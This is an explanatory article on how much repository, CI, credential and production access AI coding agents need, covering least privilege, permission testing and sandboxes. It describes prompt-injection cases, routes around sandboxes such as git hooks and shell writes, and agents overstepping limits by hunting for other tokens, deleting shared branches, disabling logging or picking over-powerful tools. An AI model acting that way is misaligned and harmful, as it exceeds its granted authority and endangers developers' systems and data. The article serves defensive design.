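# Repository, Deployment and Production Permissions for AI Coding Agents

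## What a coding agent can reach

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web service. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. Earlier coding assistants suggested text for the programmer to use, whereas an agent edits the files and runs the tests itself. It can also publish the code or alter a live system if it has the necessary access. Developers and their employers therefore have to decide how much access to give it, though much of this is decided by default.

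### The loop

On its own, the model can only produce text. It acts through a second program, called the harness. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness supplies file access, shell execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) write that loop out as a short algorithm in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The harness starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the user's request. It sends the whole list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to run a command, the harness runs the tool, appends the result, and sends the list to the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps. Coding harnesses usually check each call against their permission rules just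 before running the tool, then allow it, refuse it, or ask a person or a second model to decide.

The model holds no permissions of its own. An agent can do only what its harness and tools can do. The user's request, the source code, error messages and strangers' web pages all go into one list that the model reads.

### One bug fix, from the request to the live service

Suppose an online shop adds sales tax twice to some orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The shop's code is in a repository, which stores files and the history of their changes. The developer has one copy on a laptop, and the team shares another on a host such as GitHub. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request like this: run the tests to see what fails, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In a local session,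 all of this happens on the laptop.

The agent then saves its edit to a branch, a line of changes separate from the main version, and pushes the branch to the shared copy. It opens a pull request there, which is a proposed change that waits for checks and review before anyone merges it. The pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that build and test the code on another machine. Some of those jobs need a credential, which is a secret, such as a token, key or password, that lets its holder act on a system. One job might use a credential to download a private package, and another might use one to release the finished build.

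Once the checks pass and a colleague approves, somebody merges the change. Another CI job installs the new version in staging, the test copy of the shop, and later in production, the live system that customers use. The work may still not be finished, because the code fix doesn't correct the totals of overcharged orders already in the production database. To correct those, a person or program has to change live customer data.

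### Five layers of access

A coding agent can reach five layers: the local machine, the repository, CI, credentials and production. The word "access" is too broad for any of them, because reading, changing, deleting and granting access to others have different consequences.

| Layer | Reading | Changing | Deleting | Granting access to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local machine | Source files, shell history, stored keys | Editing files, installing packages | Erasing work that exists nowhere else | Adding a login key, loosening file permissions |
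| Repository | Private code and its history | Pushing to a branch, merging into the main version | Removing shared branches, overwriting history | Inviting a collaborator, making private code public |
| CI | Build logs and finished builds | Editing a job, starting a release | Removing a required check, erasing logs | Passing a stored secret to another job |
| Credentials | Copying a token | Replacing a key, widening its scope (the actions and resources it permits) | Revoking a key that a live service needs | Issuing a new token to a person or program |
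| Production | Customer records, live logs | Deploying a version, altering data or settings | Dropping a database, erasing backups | Creating an administrator, opening a firewall |

Read access is often riskier than it looks. An agent that reads a file of keys has in effect gained access to the credentials layer and to whatever the keys open. Deletion is harder to undo than other changes, though how hard depends heavily on the layer. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so the developer can undo the edit, but Anthropic states that actions on databases, web services and deployments get no such checkpoint. The power to grant access is the easiest to overlook. A new login key or administrator account keeps working after the agent's session has ended.

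The layers are also less separate than they look in a table. If a token on the laptop works on the production database, an agent with "only local" access can reach production too.

### Why the agent starts with the developer's permissions

When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the harness and the commands it launches run under the developer's user account. The commands normally receive the same environment variables too, where developers often keep tokens. Unless someone sets up a separate identity, the operating system cannot distinguish a command that the model proposed from one that the developer typed. Anthropic describes Claude Code's terminal access as "any command you could run". If the developer is already logged in to the company's cloud account, the agent can probably use that login too.

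A developer can limit this access by running the agent under a restricted account or in a container, and an agent hosted on a remote machine starts with whatever its operator passes in. Pirch and colleagues leave coding agents out of their security study because, they say, such products have more tightly controlled environments and privilege boundaries. That is a fair description of a hosted service, but it is hard to reconcile with an agent that has a shell on a developer's laptop.

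Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. They treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls which resources programs can use. A real kernel can enforce its decisions because it has powers that ordinary programs lack. The four general-purpose agents they tested enforced file-access rules at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. A coding harness has much the same weakness if it runs as an ordinary program under the developer's account without a sandbox (an enforced boundary on what its commands can reach).

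In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness needs the developer's approval before it edits files or runs shell commands. In auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky. These checks limit which commands run, but any command they allow still has all of the developer's access.

### "Do not touch production"

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit down, as many developers do, either in the request or in a standing file of project instructions. The instruction is added to the message list and influences what the model proposes, but it can't stop a command from running.

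A written rule about production works only if the model recognises production, and a database address in a settings file may carry no label. In a long session, the harness also compresses the message list into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. It advises putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads in every session. This keeps the rules from being lost but doesn't enforce them. Pirch and colleagues point out that in the agents they studied, only the model applies the security guidance in instruction files, so text that arrives later can override it.

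An enforced limit is enforced outside the model. If the agent has no production password and the database refuses connections from the laptop, a command to access the production database fails regardless of what the message list contains or how the model interpreted it.

Some enforced limits are easier to get around than others. A harness rule can block a command by name, but a short script may produce the same effect under another name. Rules that allow commands can also permit too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code drops a user's blanket permissions for script interpreters such as Python when it enters auto mode, because permission to run any script amounts to permission to run any code. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of permissions to drop will always be incomplete. A limit in the database or the operating system is more reliable because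 nobody has to foresee the wording of the command.

### Least privilege and blast radius

Security engineers set these limits using the principle of least privilege, which means that a program gets only the access its task requires, for only as long as it needs it. For the tax bug, that might be the shop's source files, the test command, and the right to push one branch and open a pull request. If the team later wants the agent to correct the old orders, it could issue a credential that can update only the one table and expires the same evening. People probably skip the time limit more often than the access limit, because a credential that still works next week saves them from having to issue another.

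An agent's blast radius is everything that one mistaken action could damage, given the agent's permissions. The same wrong delete command might erase a scratch folder or a shop's entire order history, depending on the account that runs it. A more capable model may make this mistake less often, but it does not have a smaller blast radius if its permissions are the same.

### Four sources of harmful action

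Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and draws several of its examples from an internal log of incidents.

- Overeager help: a login error interrupts the task, and the agent searches settings files for some other token that works.
- An honest mistake about scope: the agent deletes a resource as test data when other people share it.
- Prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has hidden in material the agent reads: a file directs the agent to send the project's secrets to an outside address "for validation".
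- A model pursuing a goal of its own: an agent might, for instance, switch off logging so that nobody notices work it was never asked to do.

The evidence for these four is uneven. Anthropic's incident log includes agents that deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. It wrote in March 2026 that it was not currently seeing models with goals of their own in practice, though it tests every release for them. This is one company's account of its own product at one date, and a short incident log is a poor basis for ranking the four by frequency.

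For someone setting permissions, the ranking matters less than it might seem. A read-only database account blocks a deletion whether the cause is zeal, confusion, an attacker or the model itself. How well written instructions work does depend on the cause. They help most when the agent is trying to comply and has understood the situation, and least against injected text, which is meant to displace them.

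### How many developers use agents, and on what terms

Coding agents are now used widely enough that these are everyday decisions, although survey estimates of their use vary. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) has the highest figures, with 90% of professional developers using agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026 and 68% using them daily. JetBrains, which sells coding agents, surveyed more than 15,000 people in coding roles worldwide and weighted the answers by region, employment and familiarity with its own products.

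Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put agent use at 59% and daily use at 37%, compared with 31% at any frequency in the company's 2025 survey. The 2026 poll reached 1,100 people in late April, including executives, students and academic researchers as well as developers, which may account for part of the gap. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that in the company's much larger annual survey, 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered the usage question used programming assistants or agents. That figure doesn't settle the matter, because it combines the two and the respondents were volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also cautions that frequent users of the Stack Overflow site are more likely to see the survey. It seems safe to assume that a majority of professional developers use these tools. Ninety per cent may be right for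 people who write code for a living, but I would not rely on the exact number.

Developers also let agents write much of their code. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents from the same survey said that agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. This figure is rough because JetBrains averaged the midpoints of answer bands. Its averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

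Much less is known about the permissions these agents hold. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 60% of respondents said they block agents from making unapproved system changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 current users of coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid-survey site Prolific, so the sample does not represent any particular population. About 38% of respondents worked on production systems, and 53% said they restricted their agents' access.

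Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy people gave their agents in each of 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. If people granted authority according to what the work required, the type of activity would probably explain more of the variation. This is only weak evidence about permissions, because the study measured autonomy by how closely someone supervises the agent, which doesn't directly measure its access to credentials, and about 70% of the variation remained unexplained.

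Anthropic's account of its own users supports this. Anthropic says that many of them set up blanket permission rules for convenience, and it describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. Useful engineering may require broad authority, or people may grant it mostly because narrow permissions are a nuisance to set up. The tax bug offers some evidence for each explanation. The code fix needed only a branch and a pull request, but correcting the old orders needed write access to live customer data, perhaps for ten minutes.

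## How much access an engineering task needs

The tax bug involved two tasks, fixing the code and correcting the old orders. If a developer grants one set of permissions for both, the agent can rewrite the order history even while it is only editing a few lines of source code. Separating the tasks first makes it much easier to decide what access each one needs.

### Deciding before the work starts

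The decision takes four steps:

1. State the result wanted, in a form that somebody can check. "New orders carry the tax once, and the tests pass" is a result, and "sort out the tax problem" is an invitation.
2. List the operations that produce that result, such as reading the source files, running the tests and pushing a branch.
3. Remove each permission in turn and ask whether the task would still succeed. If it would, leave that permission out.
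4. Set an expiry date for whatever remains.

Whether a permission is excessive depends on the result the user asked for, so that result has to be established first. *SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. One example skill collects details of the user's machine and sends a report to an outside address. This is legitimate if the user asked for a synchronised report and excessive otherwise.

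Access can also expire partway through a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that copies a timeout setting from one source file to another. The agent needs the second file for only part of the job, but an ordinary list of permitted files keeps it accessible for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the second file when the agent reaches that part and withdraws it afterwards. Most teams don't need such short-lived access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that a GitHub App, a separate identity for a program, can already obtain tokens that last an hour and work only on named repositories.

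### Permission-minimality testing

The third step can be a thought experiment or an actual one. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs the experiment to find attacks hidden in repository instruction files such as AGENTS.md. These attacks can lead an agent to request access that its task doesn't need.

In Aletheia's running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function in a shopping-cart program, but the instruction file contains a malicious instruction to upload an archive to an outside machine first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program, and connect to the outside machine. Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions, then three more times, removing a different permission each time. Every run starts from the same copy of the project, with the malicious instruction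 still in place. If the finished code passes the same tests with and without a permission, the task didn't need it.

Written out, the rule for a permission $p$ is:

$$\text{Unnecessary}(p) \iff \text{Pass}(Y) \wedge \text{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \wedge A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C)$$

Here $Y$ is the code from the full run, $Y^{-p}$ is the code from the run without $p$, and $A(C)$ is the set of operations that the sandbox configuration $C$ allows. The last condition requires that removing $p$ take away at least one allowed operation. If the agent can read a whole folder, withdrawing its permission to read one file in that folder has no effect, so a pass doesn't show that the task can be done without access to the file. Permissions also overlap in real products. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports experiments on three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in which a write that the file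 tool refused went through the shell instead.

Testing $n$ permissions takes $n+1$ runs. Shi and colleagues report that each instruction file took an average of 44 seconds and cost about 22 cents. Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files and 3 of the 85 harmless ones.

Those results are less impressive than they sound because the test was easy. Every file was tested on the same task, the function rename, with the same model, GPT-5.5. A rename needs so little access that almost any attack will need more. A dependency upgrade would be a harder test, because a legitimate upgrade also runs installers and downloads files from the internet. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a permission the rename doesn't need may be useful for another task.

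If the agent succeeds without a permission, the task can be done without it, but a failure doesn't show that the permission is necessary, because the agent may have chosen a poor plan or used up its eight turns. The test can therefore shorten a list of permissions, but it can't show that everything left on the list is necessary.

A developer can't safely remove, all at once, every permission that tested as unnecessary on its own, because some may substitute for each other. If the agent can push a branch with either the shell's git command or a separate GitHub tool, the bug fix succeeds when one is removed but fails when both are. The developer can avoid this by removing one permission at a time and repeating the test after each removal, but the final list then depends on the order of removal.

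*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, with no standard rule for choosing between them. For example, the shell's git login might reach every repository but perform only git operations, while the GitHub tool might reach just one repository but also edit its issues. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, which seems right because the choice depends on which mistake would do more harm.

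### Can a model work out the minimum?

Running experiments before every bug fix would be tedious, so it's natural to ask the model to write the permission list. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks with human-reviewed permissions. Given a task and its environment, the model must decide which files the agent may read, write or execute.

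*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models withheld access that tasks needed and also granted access that tasks didn't need. Errors increased when requests were incomplete or worded for convenience, as requests between busy colleagues often are.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic about fitting permissions to each task. Companies have traditionally given people access by job role because it was impractical to reconfigure a person's accounts for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can calculate the permissions from the task description, company policy and the agent's role when it assigns the work. Even a highly capable agent can't misuse credentials that this process withholds.

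That is true of the withheld credentials, but the calculation may have withheld the wrong ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task's boundaries can be unclear, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. A cautious arrangement would let the model propose a list of credentials but have a person or a fixed policy limit what the list can include.

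### Minimum access for eight tasks

The table applies the four steps to common kinds of engineering work. A refactor restructures code without changing its behaviour, and a dependency upgrade moves a project to a newer version of someone else's package. A schema migration changes the structure of a database. The entries are estimates based on the operations each task involves, and a company's systems may well need different access.

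| Task | Must read | Must change or run | Can leave out | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | One repository, the bug report | One branch, the tests | Stored secrets, production | When the fix merges |
| Refactor | One repository | The affected folders, the tests | Internet access, if the packages are already installed | When the change merges |
| Dependency upgrade | One repository, the package's release notes | Version files, code that calls the package, downloads from one package registry | Permission to publish packages | When the upgrade merges |
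| Failing CI job | The job's definition and logs | One branch, a rerun of the job | The values of the job's secrets | When the job passes |
| Schema migration | Table definitions, without the rows | A migration script, a throwaway database | The production password | When the script merges |
| Performance diagnosis | Production timings and query plans | A test copy, perhaps one branch | Write access to production | On a fixed date, a few days away |
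| Infrastructure change | Configuration files, current cloud settings | One branch, a preview of the change | Permission to apply the change | When the change merges |
| Live incident | Production logs, measurements, recent releases | One prepared action, such as restoring the previous version | General administrator rights | When the incident closes |

The agent needs write access to production only for the live incident, and a later section covers how to grant it. For performance diagnosis and infrastructure changes, it needs read access to live systems. The other five tasks require no access to production.

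These minimums are small partly because of how the table defines each task's result. A migration script does nothing until somebody runs it on the real database, and editing a configuration file doesn't create a server. Another person or program holds the permission for that last step. If an employer defines the result as "the database has the new column", the agent will need more permissions.

### One bug fix, counted

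Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. An older type of GitHub token with the broad "repo" scope covers all of the developer's repositories. An agent that holds one has about 40 tools to use on them, including 16 that can make changes. But summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools.

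Suppose the shop's developer has 50 repositories, like the one in the paper's worked example. The agent then holds roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, about 800 of which allow writing. Fixing the tax bug takes five, or 0.25% of what the token allows, to read the bug report, read the source files, create a branch, push the change and open a pull request. This count is crude, because some tools don't act on a single repository and some combinations are more dangerous than others, but no reasonable way of counting would close the gap.

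Even these five permissions aren't all necessary. The developer could paste in the bug report, create the branch beforehand and open the pull request by hand. The agent would then need only to read the files and push to one branch. Most teams would sensibly not restrict the agent this much, because withdrawing permission to open a pull request prevents very little harm and adds a chore for someone with every fix.

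There is more to gain from limiting access outside GitHub. On the laptop, the fix needs only one project folder and the test command, but the developer's user account can also open every other project, the saved login keys and perhaps a cloud administrator's session. CI runs its usual jobs with its own credentials, so the agent needs no CI secrets. It also needs no access to production.

Surplus access is not unique to coding agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2023 Microsoft report in which cloud identities used 1% of the permissions they held.

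They also suggest measuring how long an agent holds a permission. In a short simulation, an agent fixing a broken build starts with read access, requests write access once it has found the fault, and gives it back after pushing the fix. It holds write access for 6 minutes. If it had requested a write lease at the start, it could have held that access for 20 minutes, the longest the system allows. They chose the numbers to illustrate their proposal, so the simulation isn't evidence of how real agents behave.

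### What large projects used

The port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, tests narrow access on a much larger task than a one-line tax fix. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the Zig programming language to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would have taken a small team of engineers a year by hand. His account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

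The agents worked on a rented cloud machine and could commit and push their changes. At full scale, 64 agents shared four working copies of the repository. About two minutes into an early run, they started to interfere with one another. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes, another restored stashed changes, and then one ran a hard reset, which discards uncommitted changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid every git command except those that commit a specific file, but nothing enforced this rule. Sumner reports that the workflows then worked, but too slowly, so he split them across the four working copies.

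Some tests opened as many network connections as the machine allowed, and others started about 10,000 processes. Sumner says the tests needed stronger isolation than a written rule, so he used Linux features that cap a program's memory and processor time and keep its processes separate. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Anthropic says that Bun's existing tests all passed in CI before the merge, that 19 faults found afterwards have been fixed, and that the work cost around $165,000 at its standard prices. Neither Anthropic's guide to the migration nor Sumner's description of the workflows lists the credentials on the machine or the network addresses it could reach. The steps they describe require source code, a compiler, tests and CI, but don't seem to require customer data or a production password. Bun was a favourable case, though, because the old code was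 an exact specification and the agents could use more than a million automated checks to detect their mistakes.

*Minions*, by the payments company Stripe, describes agents that start from a chat message and finish with a pull request, with no human involvement in between. In the second part, Stripe says it merges more than 1,300 of these pull requests a week. People review them but write none of the code. Each agent runs on its own devbox, a cloud machine that holds Stripe's source code and runs services under development. The devbox is in a test environment with no real user data, no access to production services and no unrestricted internet access. Inside it, the agent has full permissions and never stops to ask for approval.

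Stripe's coding agents, called minions, get a small subset of the nearly 500 tools on a central server by default, though engineers can add more. Another control blocks destructive uses of these tools. Ordinary code pushes the branch, so the model doesn't decide how to do it. CI runs at most twice before the work goes back to a person. Stripe doesn't say which tools are in the default subset, whether any of them can change company records, or which credential the push step uses.

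Minions also account for only a small share of Stripe's AI-assisted pull requests. Stripe's *Developer keynote* says that engineers created over 57,000 pull requests with AI assistance in March 2026, when minions were shipping a little over 1,000 a week. The well-isolated minions would therefore account for roughly a tenth of the total. Stripe's description of them doesn't show what access engineers give to the other tools.

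An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, said an agent had worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). His team's agents study errors in the driving software, propose changes, run experiments and try again. The engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and Claude Code's auto mode reviews other actions.

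Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, doesn't say which driving data, computing resources or credentials the agents could use. Seven hours of experiments probably required more access than permission to push a branch. A reader who knows only that a workflow "ends in a pull request" knows what it produces, but little about what the agents could access along the way.

Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes another workflow of this kind. An employee discusses the task with one agent, which writes a prompt for a second agent, and the second agent produces the pull request. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* reports that Spotify merges more than 650 agent-generated pull requests a month. Companies publish such accounts when things have gone well, so they are evidence that valuable work can fit this pattern, but they don't establish how much work falls outside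 it.

### Does more access help with any goal?

A general argument says that all this restraint must cost something. Take any goal and any set of permissions, then add one permission. Every plan that the agent could carry out before is still available, and some new ones may be too. The best available plan therefore can't have become worse. If the set of permissions $S$ lies inside a larger set $S'$, then:

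$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi(S')} U(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi(S)} U(\pi)$$

$\Pi(S)$ is the set of plans that the permissions in $S$ allow, and $U$ measures how well a plan $\pi$ serves the goal.

AI safety researchers take the argument seriously because it applies to almost any goal. They call the idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different aims would have reason to acquire the same useful things, including access. An employer might conclude that withholding access can only hurt results, while a security engineer might conclude that a capable agent will tend to gather permissions whatever its task is.

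Mathematically, extra access can't make the best plan worse, but it may not improve it. Customer records, for example, wouldn't have helped with the translation of Zig into Rust. Stripe's figures suggest that the same is true of many ordinary code changes, although engineers presumably don't give minions the tasks that need production access.

The argument also compares the best plans, but real agents don't always choose the best one. In the Bun port, agents did worse when they had access to the full range of git commands, and telling them to avoid most of those commands helped. Stripe likewise says its agents perform best with a small, well-chosen set of tools.

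The argument for broad access is stronger within the task's own environment. Stripe gives its agents every permission on the devbox, and Sumner's agents needed to write to the whole codebase and, later, to compile it and run thousands of tests. An agent that had to ask permission before each of those actions would have been nearly useless. These projects give agents broad access to what they are working on, with little or no described access to anything else.

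There is some evidence on whether agents gather more access than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated tasks in which a less powerful tool was enough. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 6 of the 11 agents tested used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios and labelled each tool with its privilege level. The labels cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked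 better. In the best case, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

This looks more like an agent trying to get past an obstacle than one seeking power for its own sake. The difference matters less to the system's owner, because the agent uses the powerful tool either way. Even in the best case, agents failed to complete nearly half the scenarios safely, so labels and instructions can't replace an enforced limit.

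### What narrow access costs

Narrow permissions have to be updated as tasks change. Fixing a failed build in one repository requires write access there, and the next task may involve a different repository. Vorwerck reports that at Gusto, a business software company, work across repositories stalled on requests for folder access until the team adopted auto mode. An agent that stalls at 11 p.m. gets nothing done overnight, and the developer will be tempted to grant it every permission the next evening.

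*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of access controls should measure how often a control refuses legitimate actions, how much it delays work and how much effort it requires from users, as well as how many attacks it stops. The paper says that the field has no agreed criteria for this. *Permission Denied* (2026) offers one way to obtain the figures. Its framework, Boundary-Bench, takes an existing set of coding tasks, adds limits on network access, files and privileges that the operating system enforces, and measures how the agent's success and costs change as the limits tighten. Such measurements are more useful than another success story because they include the tasks that the limits prevent the agent from completing.

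Stripe's example also hides a cost. It built its isolated devboxes for human engineers long before the agents arrived, and its three million tests already existed. A company with five developers and a shared staging server would have to build the isolation first, and might reasonably decide that an afternoon's bug fixes don't justify it. Pull requests have a cost too, since someone has to review them, as a software executive argues in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*

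Some tasks need live data. A database query may be slow only with ten million real rows, and a test copy with fake customers may lack the unusual record that causes the fault. For the shop's overcharged customers, the live data itself needs fixing. A person or a separate program can apply the agent's correction, but somebody still has to check it against real orders.

People sometimes supervise an agent more closely instead of narrowing its access. One Gusto engineer uses auto mode for most tasks but switches it off for production infrastructure and checks every tool call himself. This is reasonable for a twenty-minute session, but it wouldn't work for Nuro's overnight agents because nobody is awake to check their calls.

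The objections are strongest when extra access is slow to get. If a database permission takes two days to arrive, people will request it in advance for every project and keep it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests starting with one identity that routinely has write access, making it read-only, and adding a way to request one specific operation. For most of the tasks in the table, small default permissions with a quick way to get more would probably have few drawbacks. The case for this approach is weaker for exploratory work, where nobody can list the operations in advance.

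### Many narrow agents can hold broad authority

A company that follows this advice might end up with forty agents, each with a short list of permissions. Together they can reach no more than one agent could if the lists are identical, but if the lists differ, the group can reach everything on any of them, and agents that exchange messages or files can combine those permissions.

Two agents can together publish customer data that neither could publish alone. For example, one agent reads production logs to diagnose slow pages and writes its findings in a ticket, and another reads tickets and updates the public documentation. If the first copies a customer's details into a ticket, the second could then publish them. An instruction hidden in a log entry might be enough to cause this.

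Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a rule that no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside. Giving up access doesn't lift the restriction, because the model may still have the data in its message list. Sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts, share that agent's restrictions and access budget. This would stop an agent from dividing a forbidden job among its own helpers, but the rule can't track data that passes to an unrelated agent, as in the ticket example.

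In current products, splitting a task among agents doesn't necessarily limit what each agent can access. *Ring-0 by Default* found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so a sub-agent with a small job can have all of the main agent's access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) argues that a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority, and proposes separate grants instead. A shared tool server can also widen access without anyone changing an agent's role. Stripe says that adding a tool to its server immediately makes it available across hundreds of agents, although each agent's configuration selects only a subset of the tools.

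When several agents work together, a review of permissions has to cover the whole group. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing every destructive action that a running agent can take without a new human decision, including actions through other services and through systems that issue credentials or change policies. For a group, the list should also include whatever one agent can get another to do. An agent that can only open pull requests has little power, and so does one that can only merge approved changes. But if the second agent relies on the first to report whether a change is approved, and the company deploys every merge automatically, the two together can change production.

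## Confining the agent's commands to a sandbox

A list of permissions has no effect unless something enforces it, and on a developer's own machine that is usually a sandbox. The developer sets the sandbox's limits on files, processes and network addresses once, and the operating system applies them to every command the agent runs.

### What happens to a sandboxed command

Suppose the agent fixing the shop's tax bug is about to run the tests, and the developer has switched on Claude Code's sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks the command against its permission rules, then starts it under restrictions that the operating system enforces, using a framework called Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. Every program the command starts gets the same restrictions, which matters because a test command can launch dozens of programs that don't appear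 in its text. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says Codex also applies its restrictions to the programs a command starts, including git, package managers and test runners.

One of those programs, perhaps a package installer, might try to add a line to the shell startup file in the developer's home folder. It has to open the file through the kernel, which checks whether the command may write to that location. By default, the command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. The startup file is outside these folders, so the kernel returns an error (on Linux, "Read-only file system") and the file is unchanged. The model then receives the error in the command's output.

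Sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a private network with no connection to the real one, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks direct connections to the internet. When the installer tries to reach a package registry, the proxy checks the registry's hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If the hostname is listed, the proxy makes the connection. Otherwise, in manual mode, the command waits while the developer decides. In auto mode, the model has to list the hosts a command needs before running it, and a second model reviews the list together with the command.

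Some tools, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. This is a nuisance when the shop's tests need a database on another machine, but it also means that a stray script containing the production database's address will probably fail to connect.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The harness's tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a key file doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. To confine commands, file tools and local MCP servers within one boundary, the developer has to run the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate Anthropic program called the sandbox runtime.

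### Why files and network both need limits

Restricting file access without restricting network access leaves secrets exposed. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to very little of the disk but read nearly all of it, including credential files. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also lets commands read the filesystem, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*. If the network is open, an agent following an injected instruction could read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and send them to an attacker.

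A sandbox that limits network access but not file access can still be bypassed, though it takes longer. The installer can't reach the internet from inside the sandbox, but if it can edit the shell startup file, it can add a line that runs the next time the developer opens a terminal outside the sandbox, with an ordinary internet connection.

For the same reason, some parts of a writable project folder need to be read-only. Git can run scripts called hooks at events such as a commit, and a hook that the agent wrote would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer made a commit. Claude Code and Cursor block commands from changing the hooks and Git's configuration file. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, as does the code editor Zed, whose agent isn't allowed to request an exception. The products also protect their own settings files, since an agent that could edit them might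 widen its own sandbox.

A careless exception can undo either limit. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data out, because the proxy normally checks only the hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Some programs can also give a false hostname to reach a server that isn't on the allowed list. Access to Docker's control socket, which local programs use to manage containers, amounts to access to the whole machine. Developers usually add these exceptions because a legitimate command failed, so they can easily overlook what else the exceptions permit.

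### Four kinds of boundary

Restrictions on individual commands are the lightest option. A container gives the agent its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that compromises the virtual machine's operating system still has another boundary to cross before it reaches the host. A hosted disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that a provider creates for a session on computers outside the user's control. The setup ratings below come from Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

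| Boundary | Strength | Setup effort | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Limits commands, with the same kernel and user account | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux | Readable files, plus any tools that run outside the restrictions |
| Container | Separates the whole development environment, with a shared kernel | Medium, or higher for a custom one | Folders shared with the host, credentials inside, allowed network addresses |
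| Virtual machine | Strongest separation, with its own kernel | High | The same three things |
| Hosted disposable environment | Keeps the agent off the developer's computer altogether | None, apart from an account and a connection to the repository | The copied repository, credentials issued for the session, allowed network addresses |

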